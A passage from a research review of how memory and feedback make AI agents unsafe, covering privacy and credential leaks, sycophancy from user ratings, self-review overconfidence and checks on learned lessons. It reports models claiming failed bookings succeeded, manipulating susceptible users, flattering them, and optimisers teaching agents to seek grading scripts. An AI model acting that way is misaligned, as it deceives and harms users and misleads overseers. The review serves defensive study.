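Accurate memories can cause harm too. Suppose an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes those notes in its reply. The assistant did nothing wrong when it wrote the notes, but nothing it learned from the first patient's case indicated that the details should be shared only with her.

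In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures become more common as ordinary memories build up, with no attacker involved. Counting violations over time would not show whether memory was the cause. When they did this with emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose even for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

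The researchers therefore kept the test questions the same and changed only the memory. For example, they gave the agent the first 200 messages, then asked 40 fixed questions without letting it store anything from them. They then started again with 400 messages, and so on. They also had the same model answer each question without memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe part to something the agent had retrieved.

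They did this for eight memory designs in an invented medical practice and an invented university office, each with about 4,000 messages, and also with the Enron emails. The violation rate generally rose as memory grew. In the invented offices, it reached about 30% to 50% for designs that searched the whole history for similar material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent messages. A larger store has more records about other people that might match a question, which would explain the difference. Rates were lower on the Enron emails, but the pattern was the same. Summaries added another risk. After one design summarised two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000, the agent promised a third employee £20,000.

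To test whether the rise came from the order of the messages instead of their number, the researchers shuffled them. When they rearranged blocks of 50 messages, keeping the order within each block, the rise largely remained. When they shuffled every message separately, several designs still became less safe as memory grew, though the rate fell substantially for one that organises memories as a tree. The content of the messages therefore seems to matter more than their order.

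The rates are too high to take literally. The researchers chose questions that had already caused a violation in a pilot test. Randomly chosen questions showed the same rise, but at a lower level. The automated judge also raised many false alarms. A person who checked 855 pairs of answers agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, and with 29% of those in the university office. The person found none that the judge had missed.

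Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these false alarms raise the rate equally at every memory size and so cannot create a false trend. But they don't give the judge's error rate for each size, and one kind of error probably becomes more common as memory grows. The judge sometimes mistook a person's own information for someone else's. That can happen only when the agent has an earlier record about the person, which becomes more likely as messages accumulate. Some of the rise may therefore come from the judge's errors.

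In a second experiment, the researchers placed unique strings, standing in for passwords and keys, in files used by OpenClaw and a similar agent called SecLaw. They then searched the agents' answers, files and tool calls for those strings, so they needed no judge to detect leaks. In a typical task, the agent wrote a script to check that a service was running and saved a note on how to use it. In a later session, it followed the note and exposed the credentials. Before each of 20 such tasks, the researchers inserted up to 20,000 tokens of harmless records about other development work.

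In all seven combinations of model and platform, leaks became more common as these records grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 leaked in 2 of 20 tasks on OpenClaw and 6 of 20 on SecLaw. Twenty tasks are too few to rank the models. None of the agents noticed a problem. These models are much newer than GPT-4o-mini, so harm from memory is not limited to old, weak models.

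The harmful note was the same at every memory size, so the surrounding text must have made the agents more likely to follow it. The researchers suggest that a long memory draws the agents' attention away from safety instructions, or that routine mentions of settings and services make credentials seem ordinary. Repeating the test with filler unrelated to settings and services, such as text about cooking, would help distinguish these explanations.

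### Predicting a violation before the agent answers

In the office tests, memory can cause a violation only if the agent first retrieves something unsuitable, so software can check the retrieved memories before the model writes its answer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a question with those in the memories. It also checks how old the memories are and how closely they match. If it predicts a violation, the harness can remove the suspect memories, have the model answer without any memory, or send the case for further checks.

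The monitor caught 97.0% of the violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the university office. Its reported F1 scores were 0.692 for the practice and 0.573 for the university. F1 combines recall (R), the share of violations caught, and precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). These figures imply a precision of roughly 54% in the practice and 40% in the university, so about half the alarms in the practice were false, and more than half in the university.

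The true precision is probably lower, because "correct" here means that the monitor's alarm matched the automated judge's finding. In the university office, a person confirmed only 29% of the judge's findings. If the same proportion applies to the monitor's correct alarms, only about one in nine of all its alarms in that office was a real violation. This may be acceptable if an alarm only removes a memory that the agent did not need, but it would take a lot of staff time if someone had to review every alarm. The researchers measured how well the monitor predicts violations, but not the quality of the agent's answers after the harness responds to an alarm.

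They also tested the monitor only on the office assistants. It works partly by finding a mismatch between the question and the memory, such as a different patient's name. It might miss the credential leaks, because the note that caused each leak was about exactly the task the user had requested.

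## How the source of feedback shapes behaviour

Feedback from different sources can conflict, even about the same work. Suppose the agent at the online shop releases a new checkout page. The tests pass and customers rate the page highly, but an accountant notices that every invoice now shows the wrong tax. Few customers would spot the error, and nobody wrote a test for it.

| Source | What it can observe | How it is biased | Who can manipulate it |
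|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and tools | Whatever someone built them to check | They miss every fault outside that check | The agent, if it can edit the test or satisfy it without doing the work; anyone who controls the data a tool returns |
| Users' explicit ratings | How a response looks to the person who asked for it | They favour agreeable answers and quick results, and few users give any | The agent, by flattering users or hiding failures; users who rate dishonestly |
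| Users' implicit reactions | What a user does next, such as keeping an edit or repeating a question | They reflect habit and hurry as well as quality | The agent, by avoiding work that users could reject; users who act to mislead it |
| Experts | Faults that take specialist knowledge to see | They check a small sample, against guidelines that users may not share | The agent, with work that survives a quick check; whoever writes the guidelines |
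| The agent's own judgement | Its record of the work and anything it chooses to inspect | It is overconfident and tends to miss the errors it made | Anyone who controls text the agent reads |
| Other agents | The work and records they receive | They are often lenient, and may make the same errors | The agent under review, with a persuasive account; anyone who controls text they read |

Outsiders who can add to the material an agent reads may be able to plant false lessons in it.

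What an agent learns from a user depends partly on how it asks. Users know what they want, but they often can't state it precisely or check whether they got it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) simulated non-experts who wanted a website and could describe it in only a sentence. A judge model counted how many of the website's real requirements appeared in the plan. With GPT-5, plans made through free conversation covered 50.3% of the requirements, and plans made through a series of multiple-choice questions covered 67.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, free conversation did worse than coding tools that asked the user nothing.

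### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. It reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The model had learned this behaviour in training, before the release, and ChatGPT was acting as a chat assistant rather than an agent carrying out long tasks.

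OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It reports that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Combined rewards can tip suddenly. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.2 points, while ratings favour the flattering one by 0.5. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by:

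0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.2 − 0.7w

An honest answer gets a higher reward until w reaches about 0.29, and a flattering answer gets a higher reward above that. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not give the real weights, but the example shows how a modest change in weighting could reverse which answer training rewards more.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease, and released the update.

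The A/B test was weak evidence because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later promised that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good.

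OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the new ratings signal from that of the other changes, so its account of the cause is only an early assessment. The case is stronger evidence that users' approval can fail to reveal a fault, even one that some experts have partly noticed.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when ratings are the main reward. They had other models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and rate its replies. After each round, they trained Llama on both the highly rated and the poorly rated conversations.

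In one of their four settings, the model was a simple agent with a tool for booking travel. The tool failed, but the user could not see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip or acted as if it had not used the tool. In the other settings, it encouraged harmful habits, played down the risks of actions users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views.

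Most real users would not reward such replies. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the test about harmful habits with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The users' descriptions had contained hints about who was gullible, but the result held without them.

Training can produce this because it can raise the average rating. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a good reply earns +1 from an ordinary user and −1 from a susceptible one, while a harmful reply earns the reverse. Giving everyone good replies averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful replies averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn 1.00 by giving each group the replies it rates highly. The company would see a small rise in its average rating, even though every susceptible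 user now receives harmful replies.

Two safeguards had limited success. General safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but they improved scores on standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the result, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models, and none in the model that targeted 2% of users.

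The experiment used no real users, so it can't show how many people would reward such behaviour. The researchers found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of them are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### What real users reward

Meta has since trained a model on a signal from real users, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, a program that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart. They then trained Llama3-70B using this prediction together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions, giving hearts no weight, a small weight and a larger weight, and ran each on at least a million user messages.

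Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the second version and 28% more to the third. Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain is only about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The helpfulness score fell by 4% for the second version and 16% for the third, although the study's introduction describes the 28% gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety". The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the second version and 2.8% with the third. In some conversations, the third version said goodbye in every reply.

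People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say "bye" where it did not belong. The reward model predicted hearts well, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. Better prediction would not have solved the problem, because hearts mostly measure a warm tone. Training for hearts also tended to discourage correct refusals, which users rarely like.

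Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe form, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

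Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. One said "it wasn't me". A rating given before a user feels regret can't reflect it. However, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

The newest evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than these cases imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

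When a user made an invalid moral or personal claim, raters' preference for agreeable replies varied between datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to represent people in five countries, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. The bias towards agreement therefore comes partly from whom a company asks and how, and the company can change both.

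Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a larger effect that occurs without training. Placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Many agents store facts about their users, and this result suggests that even accurate facts can make an agent too ready to agree.

The way users phrase an objection also affects whether models change their answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which casual feedback changed models' answers more than formal criticism did, even when the casual feedback gave no reasons. However, a model taught to resist users may also fail to change its answer when the user is right, according to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026).

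### Biased feedback in an agent's memory

MemEvoBench, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in April 2026, tests whether biased feedback has similar effects when an agent stores it as text. It has 108 requests for advice in fields such as healthcare and finance, and 83 tasks in which the agent uses tools such as email. The benchmark mixes sound memories with misleading ones, which are mostly accurate but leave out a warning or treat one success as a general rule.

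The agent answers three related requests in turn, and the harness adds each answer to its memory. In half of the tests, another model plays a biased user who praises risky shortcuts and criticises safe answers that take time or effort, and the harness stores these comments too. Xie and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends an unsafe amount of coffee after its users repeatedly confirm that coffee relieves headaches.

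The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses in the third round, as judged by GPT-5.2.

| Model | Advice, no feedback | Advice, biased feedback | Tool tasks, no feedback | Tool tasks, biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.8 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 79.6 | 84.4 | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.9 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 89.0 | 84.3 | 94.0 |
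| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | 94.0 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 69.2 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 80.0 | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 | 77.0 | 82.7 | 87.5 |

Biased feedback raised the unsafe rate in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The average rate rose from 75.2% to 85.5% for advice and from 84.3% to 90.1% for tool tasks. The averages with and without feedback were almost equal in the first round, before any feedback had arrived, so the feedback probably caused the later difference. For advice, the three models that were safest without feedback changed most, partly because the others had little room to get worse.

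Comparing one round with the next is less reliable. On tool tasks, the unsafe rate rose by 8.8 points over the three rounds even without feedback. But it rose by 10.9 points for two Qwen models that had no memory, so the later tasks were probably harder. The article also reports an overall second-round average of 75.2% without feedback, while its results for the nine models average 79.6%.

The tests did not include accurate or neutral feedback, so some of the effect could come from having more text about risky choices in memory, whether or not the user praised them. These rates also don't describe ordinary use, because the memories were misleading from the start.

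Xie and colleagues tried two remedies. With biased feedback, instructions to question stored advice lowered the third-round unsafe rate on advice tasks from 85.5% to 69.6%. Adding web search and a tool for correcting memories lowered it to 49.9%. On tool tasks, where agents could correct memories but not search the web, the rate fell only from 90.1% to 81.9%. The larger improvement came where agents could check their memories against outside information, though the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

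### Agents judging their own work

An agent can always judge its own work, even when no user responds and no test exists, but early results were poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023) asked models to review their answers and try again without new information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising answers that were already correct, its accuracy rose to 97.5%.

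GPT-4 could therefore fix some mistakes, but it could not reliably tell which answers were wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) similarly found that models could not reliably find an error themselves, but could correct it once someone showed them where it was.

More recent models do better at reviewing their own work when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify. One round of self-review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On a set of difficult expert questions, the five models gained between 1.2 and 7 points. But self-review hurt in one word game, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

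The revised answers also used more computing than the first ones, which may explain part of the gain. Huang and colleagues had found that extra attempts can help without review. Several copies of a model debating maths problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Whether revision helps also depends on how often the first answer is right. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the change in accuracy, here in slightly different symbols, as:

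Δ = (1 − p)r − ph

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, it repaired 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5.4% of the correct ones. But 89.3% of its first answers were correct, so it repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159. Revision raises accuracy only if the share of first answers that are correct is below r/(r + h), where r is the share of wrong answers it repairs and h is the share of correct answers it spoils. For Llama-3.1-70B, that threshold was about 87%. A stronger model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones to spoil. Across 29 models and three kinds of question, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 comparisons.

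This problem is harder for agents because they have to judge a long piece of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent using the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success rate |
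|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated successful attempts from failed ones. Given one of each, a reviewer would rate the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The reviewer gave 72% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, so an agent that stored every attempt with such a rating as a good example would keep most of its failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five of its benchmarks.

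Seeing a finished solution may make a reviewer overconfident. In one task, an agent put the chance of success at 45% before any work began, because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing plausible code, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failures with such high estimates from 72% to 45%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the reviewer became more cautious but no better at telling good work from bad.

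A different model is not necessarily an independent judge either. Before work began, the three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own work 23 points higher than other models' work, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own. Anthropic has found that using separate agents to do the work and judge it helps considerably, though the judge still tends to be lenient at first.

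Outside evidence helps because it doesn't depend on the model's own assumptions. If an agent is wrong about how a program stores dates, it may write faulty code and then approve it because of the same mistake. Running the program shows what happens, and an error message may also show where to look. In the studies that *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares, self-correction alone had mixed and often negative results, while outside checks or stronger feedback improved on the starting score every time.

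The reviewers in the programming study could read the code but not run it. One approved a single added line meant to make a library website return a new identifier. Another, told to find problems, read further and noticed that a later function still left the identifier out. A test that requested the identifier would have exposed the fault without relying on either reviewer.

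## Checks before a lesson takes effect

A developer can require a proposed lesson to pass one or more checks, known as gates, before the agent uses it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes systems that run new code in an isolated environment, have another model review the text, formally prove that a procedure obeys safety rules, or require a person's approval. According to AWS's *Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, validation is the step teams most often skip.

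The online shop example had four bad rules: enlarge the server's memory before every release (false), never remove a column during a release (applied too widely), keep the two-name procedure under the new release system (outdated), and raise the alarm's threshold before each release (approved but harmful). The table shows which gates would catch each kind.

| Gate | False | Applied too widely | Outdated | Approved but harmful |
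|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside result | Usually caught, if the test can fail | Missed if the result covers one case | Caught if the result is recent | Caught only if the result measures the harm |
| Contradiction check | Caught if a protected fact disagrees | Caught if the store contains an exception | Usually missed; may block the newer rule | Missed unless a stored rule forbids it |
| Trial on held-out tasks | Caught if it makes results worse | Caught if the tasks include exceptions | Caught if the tasks are current | Missed if the score rewards it |
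| Regression test | Caught if it breaks a solved task | Often caught | Missed if the solved tasks are also old | Missed if the score rewards it |
| Human review | Caught if the reviewer checks the evidence | Often caught in written rules | Caught if the reviewer knows what changed | Caught if the harm is visible in the text |
| Release to a few users | Caught if the damage is large | Caught if those users meet an exception | Caught if failures appear quickly | Missed if approval is the measure |

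The column on outdated rules covers only rules that are already out of date when they arrive. A false rule can pass every trial if it does little damage. For example, releases would still succeed after the agent enlarged the server, so the mistake would show up only in the hosting bill.

### Outside results and contradictions

A test result is useful evidence only if the test would have failed without the fix. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool for Claude Code that checks this. When a session repairs something, Cortex saves the broken code, the developer's request and a test as a task it can replay. It sets the task aside if the test gives the same result on the broken code and the repaired code. The shop's original tests would not qualify, because they passed on the release that stopped customers from paying.

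A contradiction check instead compares a proposed lesson with what the agent has already stored. Lam and colleagues include one in Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), a design for software that sits between an agent and its memory store. They write the proposed update as ΔM and a set of protected facts as M_core. The software rejects the update if:

ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥

This means the update and the protected facts together imply a contradiction. In practice, a model trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another would judge this. If the shop's protected facts said that the company must delete card numbers on request, the check might reject the rule against removing columns. It would accept the rule about server memory, because no protected fact contradicts it.

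SSGM is a set of design principles that has not been tested. Lam and colleagues leave it to other researchers to test whether the gates limit drift and how much they slow down writing to memory. They prove that drift stays bounded if the system regularly corrects its memory against the original records, but the proof assumes that each correction works.

The SSGM paper also acknowledges that the check can block a legitimate update, such as a user's new address. If the two-name procedure were a protected fact, SSGM would reject the rule that should replace it. A system that finds a contradiction should therefore look for newer evidence instead of automatically discarding the new lesson.

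*TRUSTMEM* (2026) checks how an update changes the memory store. Its verifier looks for important information that the update omits, existing memories that it damages, and claims that its source does not support. These checks are better suited to catching rules that lose a condition when a model shortens them. For example, "Never remove a column during a release" does not contradict the note it came from, but it omits the note's restriction to live databases.

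### Trials on new and solved tasks

The most direct check is to run the agent with and without the lesson and compare the results. The comparison can use held-out tasks, which played no part in writing the lesson, or a regression test, which repeats tasks the agent could already solve. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed edits on both earlier failures and earlier successes.

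After each batch of 48 attempts, a model proposes up to four edits to a small library of written skills. GRASP tries each edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It first repeats these tasks with the current library, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Let F be the number of earlier failures that now pass and R the number of earlier successes that now fail. F₀ and R₀ are the counts for the current library, and F(c) and R(c) those for the edited one. GRASP accepts an edit only if:

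(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀

The edit must bring a net improvement, and it must not increase the number of earlier successes that fail.

On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.6% without skills and 88.8% with GRASP. When Moll and colleagues removed the gate and applied every edit, the score was 63.5% with four proposals per batch and 40.1% with one. When they ran all the tests but ignored the results in choosing an edit, the score was 70.8% or 67.2%, depending on how they chose. The benefit therefore came from using the results, not from the extra computing. Removing only the second condition lowered the score to 81.8%, a smaller and less certain drop.

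Moll and colleagues then added the gate to five other learning methods. All five improved on familiar types of task, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but none improved on unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute GRASP's wider improvement to combining the gate with a small library that the model can edit and prune. A gate can select only from the lessons a model proposes and test them only on the tasks available to it.

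GRASP's regression test also uses so few tasks that chance can affect the result. If the agent passes each of 18 solved tasks 90% of the time, an edit with no effect would still fail the second condition about 39% of the time. An edit that lowered the success rate to 80% would pass it about 27% of the time. The gate can stop large regressions, but it also rejects many harmless edits and lets some damaging ones through.

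Cortex also requires that the agent received the new text. Giampieri tested it on an invented software project with four coding conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke. On new tasks involving those conventions, the skills and rules that Cortex kept raised the pass rate by 55 points. On ordinary bugs, which gave Cortex nothing to learn, the pass rate barely changed (−0.8 points). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 already followed most of the conventions, and its gain of 5.6 points was uncertain.

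Cortex also kept none of the 20 useless and 5 harmful suggestions that Giampieri had planted, but this is limited evidence that it filters out bad suggestions, because the agent never opened the useless ones or two of the harmful ones. Cortex tested the other three on tasks that the agent usually failed anyway, so they had little chance to cause additional failures. One of them did make the agent fail a task that it passed without the suggestion, and Cortex still reached no verdict. A gate meant to detect harm has to include tasks that the agent normally passes.

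*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) keeps a separate skill for each family of tasks, which limits how far a bad skill can spread. Before replacing a skill, the system checks the new one with four public examples, four private tests and at least six metamorphic checks, which change the input in a way that should have a known effect. For example, listing a customer's orders in a different sequence should not change the total. The new skill must improve on the private tests and keep its performance on every earlier family within a set tolerance. The metamorphic checks can expose a rule that works only on the original example, but with only four private tests, a skill that fails half the time would still pass them all about once in 16 tries.

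A similar trial can decide when to stop using notes that a developer has trained into a model. *ENGRAM* (2026) uses reserved tasks to compare the updated model without notes to the original model with notes. It retires the notes for a skill only if the updated model does well enough, both in absolute terms and relative to the original. If a skill has no reserved tasks, its notes stay. But the expected answers come from attempts judged successful, so a bad lesson could pass if a failed attempt was misjudged as a success.

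### When optimisation is repeated

A deployed agent goes through these checks many times, and each new round of changes could undo earlier improvements. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each method had 200 attempts to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 tasks, then a second round of 200 attempts on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones.

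GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt. Meta Harness uses a coding agent to edit the harness's code. RELAI-VCL can edit the prompt, tools, memory and code, and rejects any change that makes the agent worse at tasks it already solved. All three researchers work for RELAI, which developed RELAI-VCL.

The study ran each task twice per agent, so its percentages correspond to these numbers of successful trials.

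| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | Not optimised |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 24 of 44 (54.5%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 30 of 44 (68.2%) | 26 of 44 (59.1%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 34 of 44 (77.3%) |

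Only Meta Harness scored lower after the second round. Every change it proposed in that round did worse than its existing agent, yet it ended up with one of them. A gate that could reject every proposal would have kept the better agent. Total scores rose for GEPA and RELAI-VCL, but Wang and colleagues don't report the old and new tasks separately after the second round, so gains on the 10 new tasks could hide losses on the first 12.

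GEPA reportedly transferred "below the unoptimized baseline" after the first round, but the difference was one trial in 44. Its prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 and contained lessons for three named tasks, including exact file paths. RELAI-VCL's changes were more general, although both methods produced instructions for the agent to look for the script that would grade its work. That may be sensible in a project with good tests, but it can also teach an agent to pass the tests instead of doing what the user wants.

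Wang and colleagues conclude that gains accumulated only when the method checked for regressions while searching. They did not run RELAI-VCL without that check, so their experiment can't separate its effect from RELAI-VCL's other advantages, such as being able to edit more of the agent than GEPA. RELAI-VCL also finished only two trials ahead of GEPA, and with 44 trials each, two equally good agents could differ by up to about 20 percentage points by chance. GRASP's comparisons with and without its gate are stronger evidence for this kind of check.

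### Judging trustworthiness as well as success

All these trials score task success, so a lesson that makes an agent less safe can still pass. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds an evaluator to make a second judgement. In the first version, from February 2026, an executor retrieves past strategies and drafts an answer. The evaluator filters the strategies and guides a revision of the draft under written constraints. Each role has its own memory, so the evaluator also learns from earlier judgements.

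Cheng and colleagues had agents work through ordinary science, maths and tool-use tasks. They then froze the agents' memory and measured how often their responses met standards such as safety, privacy and robustness. The table compares TAME with ReasoningBank, which stores condensed lessons, and with ReasoningBank plus a separate safety model. Task scores are averages over six benchmarks, and trust scores are the change from an empty memory to the end of the tasks.

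| Model and method | Task score | Trust score, science | Trust score, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ReasoningBank | 73.6 | 81.3 → 78.3 | 73.3 → 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2, with safety model | 70.3 | 77.4 → 85.2 | 78.5 → 74.1 |
| GPT-5.2, TAME | 73.1 | 80.1 → 78.8 | 81.8 → 72.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | 66.7 | 57.9 → 55.9 | 67.3 → 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, with safety model | 63.9 | 69.0 → 70.7 | 66.6 → 67.1 |
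| Qwen3-32B, TAME | 66.3 | 72.3 → 78.7 | 78.5 → 75.4 |

TAME was about as good at the tasks as ReasoningBank and much more trustworthy when using tools, but its trust score for tool use still fell with both models. With GPT-5.2, the separate safety model scored higher than TAME on both trust measures, but its task score was about three points lower. TAME had a clear lead on tool use before it stored anything, so part of its advantage probably comes from reviewing each answer rather than from keeping better lessons. When Cheng and colleagues removed both the filtering and the revision in a smaller test, the trust score fell only from 76.0 to 74.1, which could be due to chance.

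In maths, trust scores hardly changed under any method. Tool use declined despite accurate feedback on whether each final answer was right.

A revised version of TAME admits every new lesson, with a note about its possible risks. The lesson also has a usefulness score, Q, which starts at 0.5. After each task that uses the lesson, the evaluator estimates how much it contributed, c, and updates the score:

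Q_new = Q + α · c · (r − Q)

Here r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α sets how fast the score changes. With α = 0.5 and c = 0.8, one failure lowers a new lesson's score from 0.5 to 0.3. Lessons with higher scores are more likely to reach the agent again.

This can demote a false lesson after it has caused failures, but it does not prevent the first failure. The risk note also has no effect on Q. If raising the alarm's threshold appears to succeed, that lesson moves up the ranking, and safety depends on the agent heeding the attached warning. The revised version reports a 14.6-point lead over the best earlier method on a set of competition maths problems with GPT-5.2. The February results show a 6-point lead on the same benchmark, or nine problems out of 150.

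### Human review and limited release

People who read a lesson can notice harm that no test measures. An engineer can reject "raise the alarm's threshold before each release" without running an experiment. Wang and colleagues found the task-specific lessons in GEPA's prompt by reading it, even though the prompt had raised the score on the first 12 tasks. GRASP's lessons are easier to review because it keeps an average of only five skills and records which failure led to each skill and how the skill scored.

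Reviewers are less likely to catch a bad lesson when its text looks harmless, as the workflow in the misevolution experiments did, and they can't read lessons stored in the model's weights. An agent that writes two lessons per task would also soon produce more than a small team could check carefully. Human review is therefore best reserved for rules that could move money, expose data or change how the agent is monitored.

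After these checks, a developer can run an A/B test that gives the change to only a small share of users. This exposes the lesson to situations that the earlier checks didn't cover. The test still needs a measure other than user approval, since the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update liked it.

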